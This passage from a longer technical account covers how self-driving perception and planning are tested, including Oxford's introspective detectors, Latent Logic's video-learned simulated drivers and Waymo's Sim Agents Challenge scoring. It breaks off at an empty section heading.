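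If *τ* = 0.5, *P* for Beta(9, 3) equals the chance of nine or more heads in eleven tosses of a fair coin, which is 67/2,048 or about 3.3%. The ratio (1 − *P*)/*P* is about 30, so the car offers to drive at this spot unless a wrong offer is more than about 30 times as bad as a wrong refusal.

The answer depends heavily on the threshold *τ*. With *τ* = 0.6, *P* rises to 12%, and the car refuses if a wrong offer is more than about seven times as bad as a wrong refusal. With *τ* = 0.8, the detector is more likely than not to be below standard, so the car refuses even if the two mistakes are equally bad.

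Realistic values require a much longer record. With a threshold of 0.5, the car accepts a detector that is wrong almost half the time. If the designer wants *θ* to be at least 99% and counts a wrong offer as 1,000 times worse than a wrong refusal, the record needs nearly 690 correct detections in a row at a single place. The arithmetic is almost the same as for the failure-free miles in the RAND report, but the car has to repeat the calculation for each place.

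The rule also treats observations as independent, and they often aren't. A car passing a pedestrian photographs her many times within a few seconds, and if the detector finds her in the first image, it will probably find her in the tenth. Ten such successes are weaker evidence than the formula assumes. The rule doesn't count images in which the detector correctly finds nobody. On an empty street, only false alarms enter the record, so a single one can dominate it.

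### Sixty kilometres in Milton Keynes

Gurău and colleagues tried the method on 60 km of driving in Milton Keynes, where their car had covered the same route eight times over six months. They built the record from seven of the drives, tested it on the eighth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every drive.

Labelling the pedestrians in 70,000 images by hand was impractical, so the team scored the camera's detections against those of a lidar-based detector. They checked this method on another dataset containing 3,627 pedestrians, where the lidar-based scores agreed closely, though not perfectly, with scores based on human labels.

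They tested two camera detectors: an older one that used an SVM, and MS-CNN, a neural network that was among the best of its day. For each detector, they looked up past observations in two ways. The simpler way used every earlier observation within a fixed distance of the car. The other used experience-based navigation to find earlier images that matched in appearance as well as place, so that a night drive would draw mostly on other night drives. The table gives results for *τ* = 0.6. A wrong offer is an image in which the car offered to drive although the detector had made at least one error, and a wrong refusal is one in which the car declined although the detector had made none.

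| Detector | Past images matched by | Cost of a wrong offer, relative to a wrong refusal | Wrong refusals | Wrong offers | Route with autonomy offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | place | 1 | 51.4% | 1.4% | 6.6% |
| SVM | place and appearance | 1 | 27.7% | 12.4% | 41.3% |
| SVM | place and appearance | 3 | 38.7% | 6.2% | 24.1% |
| MS-CNN | place | 1 | 39.7% | 6.9% | 16.6% |
| MS-CNN | place and appearance | 1 | 30.7% | 14.1% | 32.7% |
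| MS-CNN | place and appearance | 3 | 38.6% | 7.4% | 18.2% |

Matching by appearance let the car drive itself on much more of the route. When the researchers adjusted both versions to offer autonomy on an equal share of the route, the appearance-matching version also made fewer mistakes of either kind. The advantage was smaller for MS-CNN, probably because a stronger detector is less sensitive to lighting.

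Gurău and colleagues report that both versions made considerably fewer mistakes than a car that always offers to drive or always refuses. At this threshold the gain looks modest. If the percentages are shares of all images, the only reading on which they add up, the SVM detector made an error in about 43% of images overall and in 30% of those where the appearance-based record offered autonomy. For MS-CNN the corresponding shares were about 51% and 43%. Tripling the penalty for a wrong offer halved the number of wrong offers, but mostly because the car offered to drive less. With the SVM detector, 26% of the offers it still made were wrong, down from 30%.

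Some of these apparent errors may be mistakes in the lidar reference. The neural network appeared to make errors in more images than the older detector, but the researchers suspected that it was finding real pedestrians the lidar had missed.

The individual cases are more persuasive than the averages. The detector mistook one bicycle rack for a pedestrian on every drive, so the record of past drives marked the detector as unreliable there. Camera images were too dark on the way into a tunnel and too bright on the way out, in the same two places each time. A car that returns to the same street can predict such failures by counting earlier ones, without needing a confidence score.

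The system was far from usable for sharing the driving with a person, though. It made a separate decision for each image, and with MS-CNN at a threshold of 0.7 its decision changed about once a metre. Its longest unbroken stretch of correct predictions was 55 metres, which a car at 30 mph covers in about four seconds. Gurău and colleagues cite research in which drivers took up to 15 seconds to resume control and up to 40 seconds to steady the car. The record that used place alone at least allowed some warning, since the car could compute it before setting off and plan the hand-overs or a different route.

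### What a recording leaves out

A person drove RobotCar throughout the Oxford dataset, and the recording stays the same whatever the software under test decides. If a new planner brakes beside the parked van from the earlier example, the next image still comes from a car that did not brake. If it steers round the van, the recording has no image from the new position, and no cyclist in it will move over to make room. Engineers call this kind of test, on a fixed recording, open-loop. In a closed-loop test, the car's actions change what happens next.

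Recorded drives can therefore show whether perception detected the pedestrian. They can also show whether her path was predicted correctly, because the recording contains what she did next, at least as long as the car's behaviour would not have influenced her. They can't show whether the car would have avoided her. An error in one image is also a poor measure of danger. The Milton Keynes results count a missed pedestrian on the far pavement the same as one directly ahead, and they count a miss that lasts a tenth of a second even though the car would have had time to recover.

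How a recording is made also affects what it can reveal. Maddern and colleagues cleaned the camera lenses before each drive, which is sensible for research on localisation but removes most of the evidence about dirty lenses. In Milton Keynes, a pedestrian hidden from both the camera and the lidar left no entry in the record, so the experiment could not have included the woman behind the van.

### From classifiers to whole systems

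Daftry, Zeng and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University took a different approach to introspection in *Introspective Perception* (2016). They credited the Oxford work but objected that it had to examine the output of each perception system, so engineers would need a new method for every system. They instead trained a separate network to predict failure from the camera input alone. One half of the network processed single images and the other the motion between images, and together they produced a score from 0 to 1 for how likely the perception system was to fail.

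Their test vehicle was a small drone that flew among trees on a light tether. To get training examples, they compared its usual single-camera perception with a more reliable pair of cameras, and measured how often the single camera correctly predicted which flight paths would end in a collision. When the predicted chance of failure passed 0.5, the drone stopped following its plan and moved sideways for three seconds to get a better view before carrying on. The failure predictor needs only the input, so the approach works with any perception system. The emergency moves were less general, because the team had designed them by hand for failures it already knew about, such as sudden rotation and bad exposure.

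Later work in robotics combined predicting perception errors from images with learning from experience in each place. Before it goes anywhere new, a robot learns what kinds of image lead to perception errors. Once at work, it learns which of those errors make its tasks fail and plans its routes to avoid them. This improves on a record of past performance alone, which is no help on a street the car has never visited.

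In Oxford, the doctoral thesis *Predicting and improving perception performance for robotics applications*, deposited in 2019, combined performance records with introspection and applied both to neural networks. Averaging over many boundaries takes a lot of computation with a neural network, because the obvious method is to train and run several networks and compare their answers. The thesis presents a way to get reliable uncertainty scores with less computation and builds it into Faster R-CNN, a widely used object detector at the time. It also shows that detectors trained for one particular place can outperform general ones. McAllister and others had proposed in 2017 that a car should pass its uncertainty from each module to the next. The 2023 paper on self-assessing object detectors by Oksuz, Joy and Dokania, at FiveAI, belongs to the same line of work.

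The original method is harder to apply to the end-to-end systems that Wayve and others were selling by 2026, because these may not have a separate pedestrian detector whose successes can be counted. A developer could instead record something else at each place, such as how often the safety driver had to take over. But takeovers are much rarer than detections, so the record would take far longer to build.

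## Simulated drivers learned from traffic video: Latent Logic

In a simulator, unlike a recording, the car under test steers and brakes for itself, and the traffic around it has to respond. Suppose the test car slows to 20 mph beside the parked van, while the simulator replays the car 20 metres behind it from a recording in which that car stayed at 30 mph. About four and a half seconds later, the replayed car hits the back of the test car. An attentive driver would have braked, so the collision isn't evidence against the planner.

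Latent Logic worked on replacing such traffic with simulated road users that react to the vehicle under test. It aimed to learn their behaviour from ordinary traffic camera footage.

### Replay and hand-written rules

The usual alternative to replay is a hand-written rule. nuPlan, a benchmark for planning software, offers both, as *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) describes. Its rule-based cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which sets a car's acceleration to

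*a* × (1 − (*v*/*v*₀)⁴ − (*g*/*s*)²).

Here *a* is the car's normal maximum acceleration, *v* its speed, *v*₀ its desired speed, *s* the gap to the vehicle ahead and *g* the desired gap. The desired gap grows with speed and is larger still if the vehicle ahead is slower.

For example, a simulated car might be travelling at its desired speed of 30 mph, with *a* set to 1.5 metres per second squared and a desired gap of 22 metres (2 metres plus one and a half seconds of travel). If the test car pulls in 10 metres ahead at the same speed, the formula gives braking of 7.3 metres per second squared, an emergency stop. Many human drivers would lift off the accelerator and let the gap open. While the test car was still edging over from the next lane, the formula produced no response, because it only takes account of the vehicle directly ahead. *nuPlan-R* (2025) criticises IDM for this. A companion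 rule for changing lanes, MOBIL, picks the change that causes the least braking overall, according to the review *Adversarial and Reactive Traffic Entities for Behavior-Realistic Driving Simulation* (2024).

*Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) calls both rules "overly accommodating". In a safety test, a planner that forces its way into small gaps will look safe if the other drivers always brake for it.

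Rules are even harder to write for pedestrians and cyclists. nuPlan replays their recorded movements even when its cars react, on the grounds that their behaviour is often uncooperative and hard to model. The pedestrian behind the van would therefore step out at the recorded moment whatever the test car did. Most of the common simulators listed in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) still offer replay, rules or both, and some also offer learned road users.

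### From a traffic camera to a simulated roundabout

Behbahani, Shiarlis and colleagues (2018) set out Latent Logic's alternative, ViBe (short for "video to behaviour"), in *Learning from Demonstration in the Wild*. They had only video to work from, 850 minutes of it from one camera above a roundabout in Purmerend, in the Netherlands. *Simulating Emergent Properties of Human Driving Behavior* (2019) used 45 minutes of data from one stretch of a Californian highway, 15 for training and 30 for testing, and those data already gave the vehicles' positions.

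They found the road users with Mask R-CNN, an object detector already trained on a large general collection of images, and kept only its detections of cars, buses, trucks, pedestrians and bicycles.

They then had to convert positions in the image into positions on the road. Engineers normally calibrate a camera by photographing a checkerboard, but the team had no access to this one. Instead, they marked the same landmarks in the camera image and in a Google Maps satellite image of the roundabout, and used the matching points to correct the lens distortion and work out the camera's viewpoint. A single image gives only an object's direction, so to get its distance the software assumed that every object of a given class was at the same height above the ground. If a camera is 8 metres up and a van is 40 metres away, an assumed height that is half a metre too low puts the van about three metres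 too far away.

The last step was tracking. The team trained a network to recognise when two pictures showed the same vehicle, without hand-labelled data. A simple tracker first produced short, reliable tracks by checking how much the boxes around objects overlapped from one frame to the next. Pictures from the same track served as examples of a match, and pictures from tracks far apart in time as mismatches. In the full system, a Kalman filter predicted each vehicle's next position on the road, and the software searched near that point for a detection of similar appearance. If it found none, it used box overlap, and if that also failed, it chose the nearest object.

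Behbahani and colleagues labelled 43 trajectories by hand to compare the tracker with two others. Identity F1 measures how consistently a tracker keeps the same label on each vehicle, and combines the two measures below it.

| Measure | Box overlap only | Deep SORT | ViBe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks produced (true number: 43) | 400 | 129 | 97 |
| Identity F1 | 51.1% | 68.1% | 70.5% |
| Identity precision | 50.3% | 66.6% | 68.1% |
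| Identity recall | 51.8% | 69.7% | 73.1% |

ViBe's lead over Deep SORT, a leading tracker of the time, is small, and 43 trajectories from one scene is a small sample. ViBe still produced more than two tracks per journey on average, and the team attributes the extra tracks to split journeys rather than false detections. Splits could affect the learning, because the team gave each simulated car the end of its recorded track as its goal, so a track that broke off halfway round the roundabout would have set the goal there.

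The team rebuilt the roundabout in Unity, a commercial game engine, using Google Maps as the reference for roads, pavements and zebra crossings. The simulator could start from any moment in the video, replay the recorded road users from there, and let a neural network control selected cars. For each of these cars, the network received simulated 360-degree lidar readings, the car's heading and speed, its distance from its goal, and the exit it should take. The network then output how far and in which direction the car should move next.

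All the simulated cars shared one network, which chose each car's move separately. Choosing all the moves together would involve an impossible number of combinations, since twenty cars with ten options each have 10²⁰ joint moves. It would also have to account for the changing number of cars on a roundabout.

### Behavioural cloning and its compounding errors

The simplest way to train the network is behavioural cloning. For each moment in the recordings, engineers pair the situation, called the *state* in machine learning, with the action the driver took. They then train the network to produce that action when given the state.

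Suppose a cloned car drives round the roundabout at 8 metres per second and its network steers it one degree too far outwards. After one second the car is 14 cm wide of its proper path, and some real drivers were probably that wide too. After five seconds without correction it is 70 cm wide and close to the kerb. If no recorded driver went there, the network has no example of how to steer back.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that if a cloned program makes an error with probability *ε* at each step in situations the expert also met, it can make up to *T*²*ε* mistakes over *T* steps. At an error rate of one in a thousand and 15 steps a second, the frame rate of the Purmerend video, the program would make an average of 0.15 mistakes in ten seconds and 0.6 in forty if errors did not affect later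 steps. If every step after the first error were also a mistake, the averages would be about 11 and 149, so driving four times as long would produce about 14 times as many mistakes.

Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger, is to let the program drive, ask the expert what to do in the situations it gets into, add the answers to the training data and repeat. The side cameras that Wulfmeier describes for lane keeping supply similar corrections with less effort. Behbahani and colleagues could use neither method, because they could not question the drivers in the video and had no pictures of what those drivers would have done from a worse position.

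### Two networks in competition

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) had presented a method for a learner that has a fixed set of recordings and can't ask for more. The method, known as GAIL, trains two networks against each other.

One is the policy, which controls the simulated car. The other is the discriminator, *D*, which receives a state *s* and an action *a* and outputs the probability that they came from the policy and not from a real driver. Training works on the quantity

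E[log *D*(*s*, *a*)] over the policy's driving + E[log(1 − *D*(*s*, *a*))] over the real driving,

where E means the average. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise this quantity and the policy to lower it. If the discriminator separates the two sources well, giving 0.95 to the policy's actions and 0.05 to the real ones, the total is about −0.1. If the policy's driving is so lifelike that the discriminator can only answer 0.5 to everything, the total falls to −1.39, the lowest value it can have against the best possible discriminator.

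The policy improves by reinforcement learning, which means trying actions and making the ones that bring a higher reward more likely. The reward at each step is −log *D*(*s*, *a*), where *D*(*s*, *a*) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the move is artificial, so nobody has to write a definition of good driving. A move rated 95% likely to be artificial gets a reward of 0.05, and one rated 10% likely gets 2.3.

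Behavioural cloning compares the policy with people only in situations that people got into, while GAIL also scores the situations that the policy gets into. Real drivers seldom drift to the kerb, so if the policy does, the discriminator can identify its driving as artificial, and the policy loses reward. Ho and Ermon describe the aim as making the policy visit each state, and take each action there, as often as the expert does. They also point out that an exact match would be a mistake, because the policy would have to avoid every situation missing from the recordings, and any finite set of recordings leaves out most possible situations. A discriminator network avoids this problem by generalising from the recorded cases to similar ones.

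At the start of GAIL training, the policy drives straight off the road, so the discriminator soon learns to distinguish nearly all of its behaviour from human driving. All its actions then receive almost no reward, and the policy gets little information about which were better.

In *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning for Driving Simulation*, Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues (2018) found that a policy trained to control a single car in a scene performed badly when it controlled every car, because the surrounding cars no longer behaved like those in its training. Their method, PS-GAIL, gradually increases the number of cars the policy controls during training.

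### Horizon GAIL

Behbahani and colleagues instead lengthened the simulated drive gradually during training. In their method, Horizon GAIL, each training episode starts from a moment in a real driver's journey, and the policy then controls the car for *H* steps before the simulation stops. *H* starts at 1, so the car is always in a realistic situation and the discriminator has to judge the action itself. As *H* grows, the policy has to deal with more of the consequences of its own actions. With no limit on *H*, the method is ordinary GAIL.

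Even at *H* = 1, Horizon GAIL differs from behavioural cloning because the simulator carries out the network's action and the resulting situation counts towards the score. Behavioural cloning trains the network to reproduce the recorded action without simulating its result.

A policy that trained on one-step drives could become short-sighted, for example by speeding up because the car ahead is still one step out of reach. A third network, the critic *V*, prevents this by estimating how much reward would have followed if the drive had continued. For *H* = 3, the policy's score is

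*r*₁ + *γr*₂ + *γ*²*r*₃ + *γ*³*V*(*s*₄),

where *r*₁ to *r*₃ are the rewards at the three steps, *s*₄ is the situation in which the simulation stopped, and *γ* is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

The team trained each model for 5,000 rounds of 1,024 simulated steps and added one step to *H* every 100 rounds, so the longest drive in training was 50 steps. That is a little over three seconds if the simulator ran at the video's frame rate. They also tried adding a step every 50 or 200 rounds, which would end at 100 or 25 steps, and saw no significant difference in performance.

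### How the simulated cars drove

The researchers compared Horizon GAIL with behavioural cloning, ordinary GAIL and PS-GAIL. All four methods used the same data, inputs and outputs, and the researchers tuned each method's settings separately. The video yielded about 10,000 car trajectories, which they split by time so that no test trajectory overlapped with a training one. Each method then controlled all the cars for four separate stretches of 4,000 steps, each about four and a half minutes at the video's frame rate.

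They counted how often the simulated cars collided and how often they failed to reach their goals. They also compared the distributions of speed, of position on the road, and of the two jointly in simulated and real traffic. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 (using base-2 logarithms) when they don't overlap. If half of the real cars were slow and half fast, while 90% of the simulated ones were slow, the divergence would be about 0.15.

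Horizon GAIL did best overall and had the fewest collisions. Ordinary GAIL and PS-GAIL did relatively poorly, and their training was unstable, so the researchers reported the best of the 5,000 rounds for every method. PS-GAIL was also hard to tune, because the discriminator quickly learned to spot the added cars if the researchers introduced them too soon. Behavioural cloning beat both GAIL and PS-GAIL on the measures, which Behbahani and colleagues attributed to the large amount of data. Ho and Ermon had likewise written that cloning tends to succeed only when data are plentiful. But maps of the cars' paths looked worse for cloning, because small errors accumulated and the cars soon left any plausible route.

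The paper presents these results only as charts, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the differences. All the results come from one roundabout. Behbahani and colleagues criticise hand-written simulated road users for not working in new places, but they did not test their own at a second site.

Their tests also ran the same policy in every simulated car and compared the cars' overall pattern with the recording. They did not test how those cars respond when a self-driving car does something that the recorded drivers did not, which a developer would want to know. Cars can match the real spread of speeds and positions exactly and still brake at the wrong moments. The 2026 survey of traffic simulation treats matching the statistics of real traffic and reacting plausibly to an arbitrary intervention as separate goals, either of which people may mean by "realistic". *ReactSim-Bench* (2026)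 still describes the testing of reactions as insufficient, and supplies test cars that deliberately depart from the recording.

### The missing collisions

Before training, the researchers deleted every trajectory that involved a collision or a very high speed, because they regarded these as tracking errors. They were almost certainly right about the collisions. If each of the 10,000 cars drove about 100 metres in view of the camera, they covered about 620 miles in total, which is about as far as RobotCar drove in Oxford and much too short a distance to expect a real crash.

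The deletions probably removed some near misses too. Where positions can be off by a metre or more, two cars that passed within half a metre of each other may overlap in the reconstruction, and the filter cannot distinguish this from an error. It would remove some drivers who pulled out too late or misjudged a gap, the drivers a safety test most needs.

The training method adds to this effect. The reward −log *D* is never negative, and a collision ends the training episode, so a car that crashes collects no further reward. Simulated cars therefore learn to avoid collisions partly because of the scoring, regardless of what the recorded drivers did. This helps keep simulated traffic flowing, but it makes the cars more careful than a tester may want.

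When engineers use such traffic to estimate a failure probability, the simulated road users become part of *p*, the model of ordinary traffic. If *p* contains nobody who looks the wrong way at a give-way line, the estimate leaves out every crash that such a driver would cause. Careful simulated drivers can also hide the planner's mistakes, because a simulated car that always brakes in time prevents the crash when the test car cuts in badly. Many of the collisions that still happen in simulation occur because the network has drifted into an unfamiliar situation, and there is no reason to expect them to be as frequent as human errors or to resemble them.

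Latent Logic shared this weakness with most of the field. *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* found in 2025 that most methods still imitated normal driving and learned from data with very few accidents. The Michigan highway study used a separately trained network to produce dangerous driving.

The paper's other large omission is that it does not model how people outside cars behave. The detector found pedestrians and cyclists, but the tests replayed their recorded movements, as nuPlan does, so the woman behind the van would have been no more responsive in ViBe than in the older simulators.

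### The company and its sale

Shimon Whiteson and João Messias founded Latent Logic in 2017. Whiteson had come to Oxford in 2015 after eight years at the University of Amsterdam, where he rose from assistant to associate professor, according to the page of his research group, WhiRL. The company, first named Morpheus Labs, planned to build robots for care facilities before it turned to driving, according to SiliconANGLE's *Waymo acquires AI-powered simulation startup Latent Logic* (2019).

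Latent Logic's marketing claimed more than its paper showed. *Waymo buys Latent Logic for simulation of human behavior* (Crowe, 2019) quotes an archived version of the company's website, which promised artificial behaviours "indistinguishable" from the recorded ones and virtual humans that were "completely realistic". In the paper from the previous year, the simulated cars still collided with each other and sometimes missed their exits. The website's argument against hand-written behaviour was sounder. It said that nobody can describe in advance what people will do in every situation, so a simulated road user that follows hand-written rules will lack flexibility.

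The British government supported the work through a competition for simulation projects that opened in January 2018. The Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles' *Collaborative R&D Competition Results* lists six winners. Latent Logic led the largest consortium, OmniCAV, which had 11 members and a £2.7 million grant to develop a certification tool for self-driving cars. It was also a partner in VeriCAV, which had a £2.4 million grant and planned to generate test scenarios automatically and fill them with realistic virtual road users. HORIBA MIRA, VeriCAV's lead partner, claimed in its announcement *Smart simulation will speed up safe deployment of CAV technology* that no commercial product yet had virtual road users with sophisticated decision-making.

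In the University of Warwick's announcement *New £2.7m research programme will use Artificial Intelligence powered pedestrians*, Latent Logic's chief executive, Kirsty Lloyd-Jukes, said virtual driving tests were "the only way" to find out whether driverless cars could handle British roads. The same announcement set out plans to check the simulator against measurements from real roads, and to finish with a car driving on a test track and then in traffic. Those plans describe what simulation can support better than her claim does, because the realism of the simulated road users also needs testing.

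Waymo announced on 12 December 2019 that it was buying the company for an undisclosed price. Lloyd-Jukes, the founders and key engineers joined Waymo's research team but stayed in Oxford, which became Waymo's first European engineering hub. Waymo had said in July that it had driven 10 billion miles in simulation, so it had an obvious use for more lifelike simulated traffic. The University of Oxford's version of the announcement also mentioned predicting what real road users will do and planning the car's own driving, both of which can draw on the same models of human behaviour.

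SiliconANGLE wrote that Latent Logic would probably continue its two government projects. In later accounts of the projects, Aimsun, a traffic-modelling firm in both consortia, doesn't list Latent Logic as a partner in either and names itself as OmniCAV's lead. Whiteson kept his Oxford professorship while working for Waymo, where he and his colleagues built simulated road users from the company's own driving data and tested how realistic they were.

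## How realistic simulated road users are: evidence from Waymo after 2019

Two and a half years after buying Latent Logic, Waymo published *Symphony* (Igl, Kim and colleagues, 2022), a method that made simulated drivers crash much less often. The team included Kyriacos Shiarlis and Shimon Whiteson, who had both worked on the Purmerend roundabout study. That study used video from a traffic camera, while *Symphony* used recordings that Waymo's cars had made of the traffic around them. There were 1.1 million recordings of 30 seconds each, about 9,000 hours if none overlap, compared with 14 hours of video from the roundabout.

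### Deleting the traffic that looks wrong

Symphony runs 16 copies of the same scene in parallel, and the simulated cars act slightly differently in each. A discriminator, as in GAIL, scores how artificial each car's situation looks at every step. Every two seconds the simulator ranks the copies by their cars' most artificial moments, deletes the less realistic half and duplicates the rest.

Pruning removes variety as well as errors, because it tends to remove manoeuvres that are hard to simulate. Right turns became too rare in the team's tests. Symphony therefore has a second network that gives each car a route at the start, choosing each route about as often as real drivers do. All 16 copies share the route, so pruning can't favour easy routes.

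Each test lasted ten seconds. The learned policy controlled the car that had made the recording and one other vehicle, while all other road users repeated their recorded movements. The last column of the table shows how far the mix of turns departed from the real mix (Jensen–Shannon divergence, multiplied by 1,000).

| Simulated drivers | Runs with a collision | Time spent off the road | Mismatch in turns |
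|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 16.65% | 2.16% | 2.82 |
| Cloning with pruning | 1.84% | 0.35% | 5.28 |
| Cloning with pruning and routes | 1.80% | 0.34% | 1.24 |
| Replay of the recording | 0.99% | 0.40% | |

Replay also shows some collisions, because perception errors and rectangular outlines make cars overlap that never touched. If that accounts for 0.99 of the 1.80 percentage points, about one run in 120 still contained an artificial collision. At an average of 30 mph, this is roughly one every ten miles, whereas American drivers have a reported crash about once in 500,000 miles. The simulator's collision rate therefore can't be used directly as an estimate of the real crash rate. The gap between the full method and replay widened in harder tests. Over 20 seconds, the full method had collisions in 7.8% of runs, against 2.4% for replay.

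### Reinforcement learning for the hard scenes

Later in 2022, another Waymo team that included Whiteson studied how well imitation can train the car's own planner. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu et al., 2022) used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second scenes. The team ranked the scenes by difficulty, using a classifier that predicted where an existing Waymo planner would crash or nearly crash. A planner trained by imitation on all the recordings collided or left the road in 4.35% of ordinary test scenes and 9.74% of the hardest 1%.

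Their remedy was to train the planner to maximise two things at once:

total reward + *λ* × average log-probability of the human driver's action.

The reward is a penalty that starts when the car comes within a metre of another vehicle or the road edge and grows as the gap closes. The number *λ* sets the weight given to imitation. In familiar situations the planner mostly copies people, and in situations that the recordings don't cover it has to rely on the penalty. The table shows results after training on the hardest 10% of scenes, which gave the best results for every method.

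| Planner | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance covered, relative to the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Adversarial imitation (a GAIL variant) | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

The combined method cut failures in the hardest scenes by 38% compared with the best imitator. In one of those scenes, a pedestrian came out from a double-parked car, and the combined method left room for her while the imitator hit her. Across all scenes it did no better than adversarial imitation, and it drove about a tenth less distance, so some of its safety may come from driving more cautiously.

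The other road users in these tests only replayed their recorded movements. Lu and colleagues sorted 40 failures of the combined planner by cause and found that in 15, a replayed road user ran into the planner's car after it had departed from the recording. This happened in 6 of the imitator's 40 failures. Lu and colleagues called reactive simulated road users a promising next step.

The two experiments addressed the scarcity of data for the scenes that matter most. Newer models have since replaced the networks used in both experiments, but that data is still scarce.

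### How the Sim Agents Challenge scores realism

Researchers had used their own measures of realism, which made their simulators hard to compare. In 2023 Waymo opened a public contest with a common score, which Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) describe in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*. Entrants receive a map and about one second of recorded movement, then must simulate the next eight seconds 32 times for up to 128 cars, cyclists and pedestrians. This goes further than Latent Logic's work, which had replayed recorded pedestrians and cyclists instead of simulating them.

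Every scene has only one recorded future, so nobody can compare the full range of simulated futures with the full range of real ones. The contest instead measures how probable the recorded future is, judging by the 32 simulated ones. For each road user and each feature, such as speed, the scoring software sorts the simulated values into the bins of a histogram. At each time step *t* it looks up *pₜ*, the share of simulated values in the bin that contains the recorded value. The score for the feature is

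exp(average of log *pₜ* over the time steps).

Suppose a recorded cyclist's speed falls half the time in a bin that holds 40% of the simulated speeds, and half the time in a bin that holds 10%. Her score for speed is √(0.4 × 0.1) = 0.2. A model that always produces the same future scores badly whenever real people do something else. In the first contest, 32 varied futures from one model scored 11% better than 32 identical ones.

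A perfect copy of the recording doesn't score 1, because the histogram ignores when in the eight seconds each value occurred. If a car spends half its time in each of two speed bins, 32 exact copies still give a *pₜ* of 0.5. Montali and colleagues scored the recording itself to find the practical ceiling, which was 0.722 that year. The best simulator entered scored 0.645.

The 2025 version, which Waymo's *Sim Agents* sets out, has ten features in three groups:

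- Motion covers speed, acceleration, turning rate and the change in turning rate.
- Interaction covers collisions, distance to the nearest object and time to collision.
- Map covers leaving the road, distance to the road edge and running a red light.

The overall score is a weighted average. In the first contest, collisions and leaving the road counted double. According to *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), speed makes up 5% of the 2025 total.

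Waymo held no formal contest in 2026 but kept the leaderboards open, according to Waymo's *Challenges*. In March, *AutoWorld* (Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart, 2026) reported scores of 0.7865 for its own system, 0.7864 for DecompGAIL (a descendant of GAIL) and 0.7858 for SMART-R1. The ceiling and the simplest baseline in the table come from *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026).

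| Simulated road users | Motion | Interaction | Map | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps the same speed and heading | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| AutoWorld | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The recording itself | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.83 |

The leading systems have closed about 89% of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling. Hand-written rules can also close a fair part of it. SUMO, a long-established traffic simulator built on such rules, scored 0.653 under the 2024 version of the measures, according to *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025).

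### What a high score leaves out

A score near the ceiling means that, over eight seconds of mostly ordinary traffic, simulated road users keep about the same speeds, distances and road positions as real ones. It gives almost no information about crashes, because the 44,920 test scenes add up to only about 100 hours. Even if every scene had 50 cars moving at 30 mph, American drivers would have about 0.3 reported crashes in that much traffic. An entry whose road users never collide therefore loses almost no points.

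Montali and colleagues recognised this problem. Several entrants had searched for futures without collisions, and one discarded futures that contained them. The organisers pointed out that distracted drivers exist, so avoiding collisions in this way removes rare but real behaviour. Discarding collisions can also hide crashes that the car under test caused, making it look safer than it is. If a developer puts a real planner in the scene, Symphony's pruning could similarly hide crashes that the planner causes, because they also look unlike the recordings.

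A higher score also does not guarantee fewer artificial collisions. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), an imitation model had the best score, 0.755, but collided more often than a model that scored 0.725 and had learned mainly by driving among copies of itself. Errors in the recordings distort the score too. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) estimates that in about 6% of scenes, noise makes a real car appear to hit the road edge, so a simulated driver is marked down for staying on the road there.

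The contest leaves out some situations by design. Entrants control the car that made the recording as well as the traffic around it, so the score doesn't show how the traffic would respond to someone else's planner. The simulation also omits road users who come into view after the first moment, so a planner that sped past a van would never encounter a pedestrian who had been hidden behind it. Montali and colleagues said in 2023 that they planned to reward realistic arrivals, but Waymo's rules still exclude road users who arrive later. The score covers only selected road users, which is why *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) separately reports collisions and traffic violations for all moving road users.

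Developers now train simulators directly on the score. *RLFTSim* (2026) uses it as the reward in reinforcement learning. This is a reasonable way to improve a simulator, but the score then becomes weaker evidence about anything it doesn't measure.

Some teams run the missing tests themselves. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues put outside planners into AutoWorld's simulated traffic, using scenes from nuPlan. The test car and a simulated road user collided in 10.5% of runs with a rule-based planner and 13.1% with a learned one. The rates for Nexus, an older system, were 34.5% and 38.3%. AutoWorld is clearly better, but its traffic still collides far more often than real traffic.

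### Simulating what the sensors would record

Most of this work represents traffic as boxes moving on a map. A driver who slows at a blind junction is responding to a wall or a parked van, but a program that has only boxes can learn that drivers slow there but not why. AutoWorld therefore includes a world model, a network that learns from lidar recordings to predict how the scene around the car will develop. In the nuPlan scenes with the most hidden road users, a comparable program that used only boxes had a collision rate of 58%. Adding lidar readings directly reduced this to 43%, and AutoWorld's world model reduced it to 15%.

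Other world models generate camera images, so a test can include the car's perception, which the Sim Agents Challenge leaves out. *Making the World React Realistically* (2026) tests one on 288 unusual scenes, with a driving model that sees only the simulated front camera. It compares the other cars' braking and time to collision with the recordings, and uses a separate AI model to check whether their brake lights and indicators are correct. Each run lasts six seconds. Realistic images don't prove that the cars behave realistically, and the cars in this simulator still learn their behaviour by imitating recorded traffic.

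### An attentive driver as the benchmark

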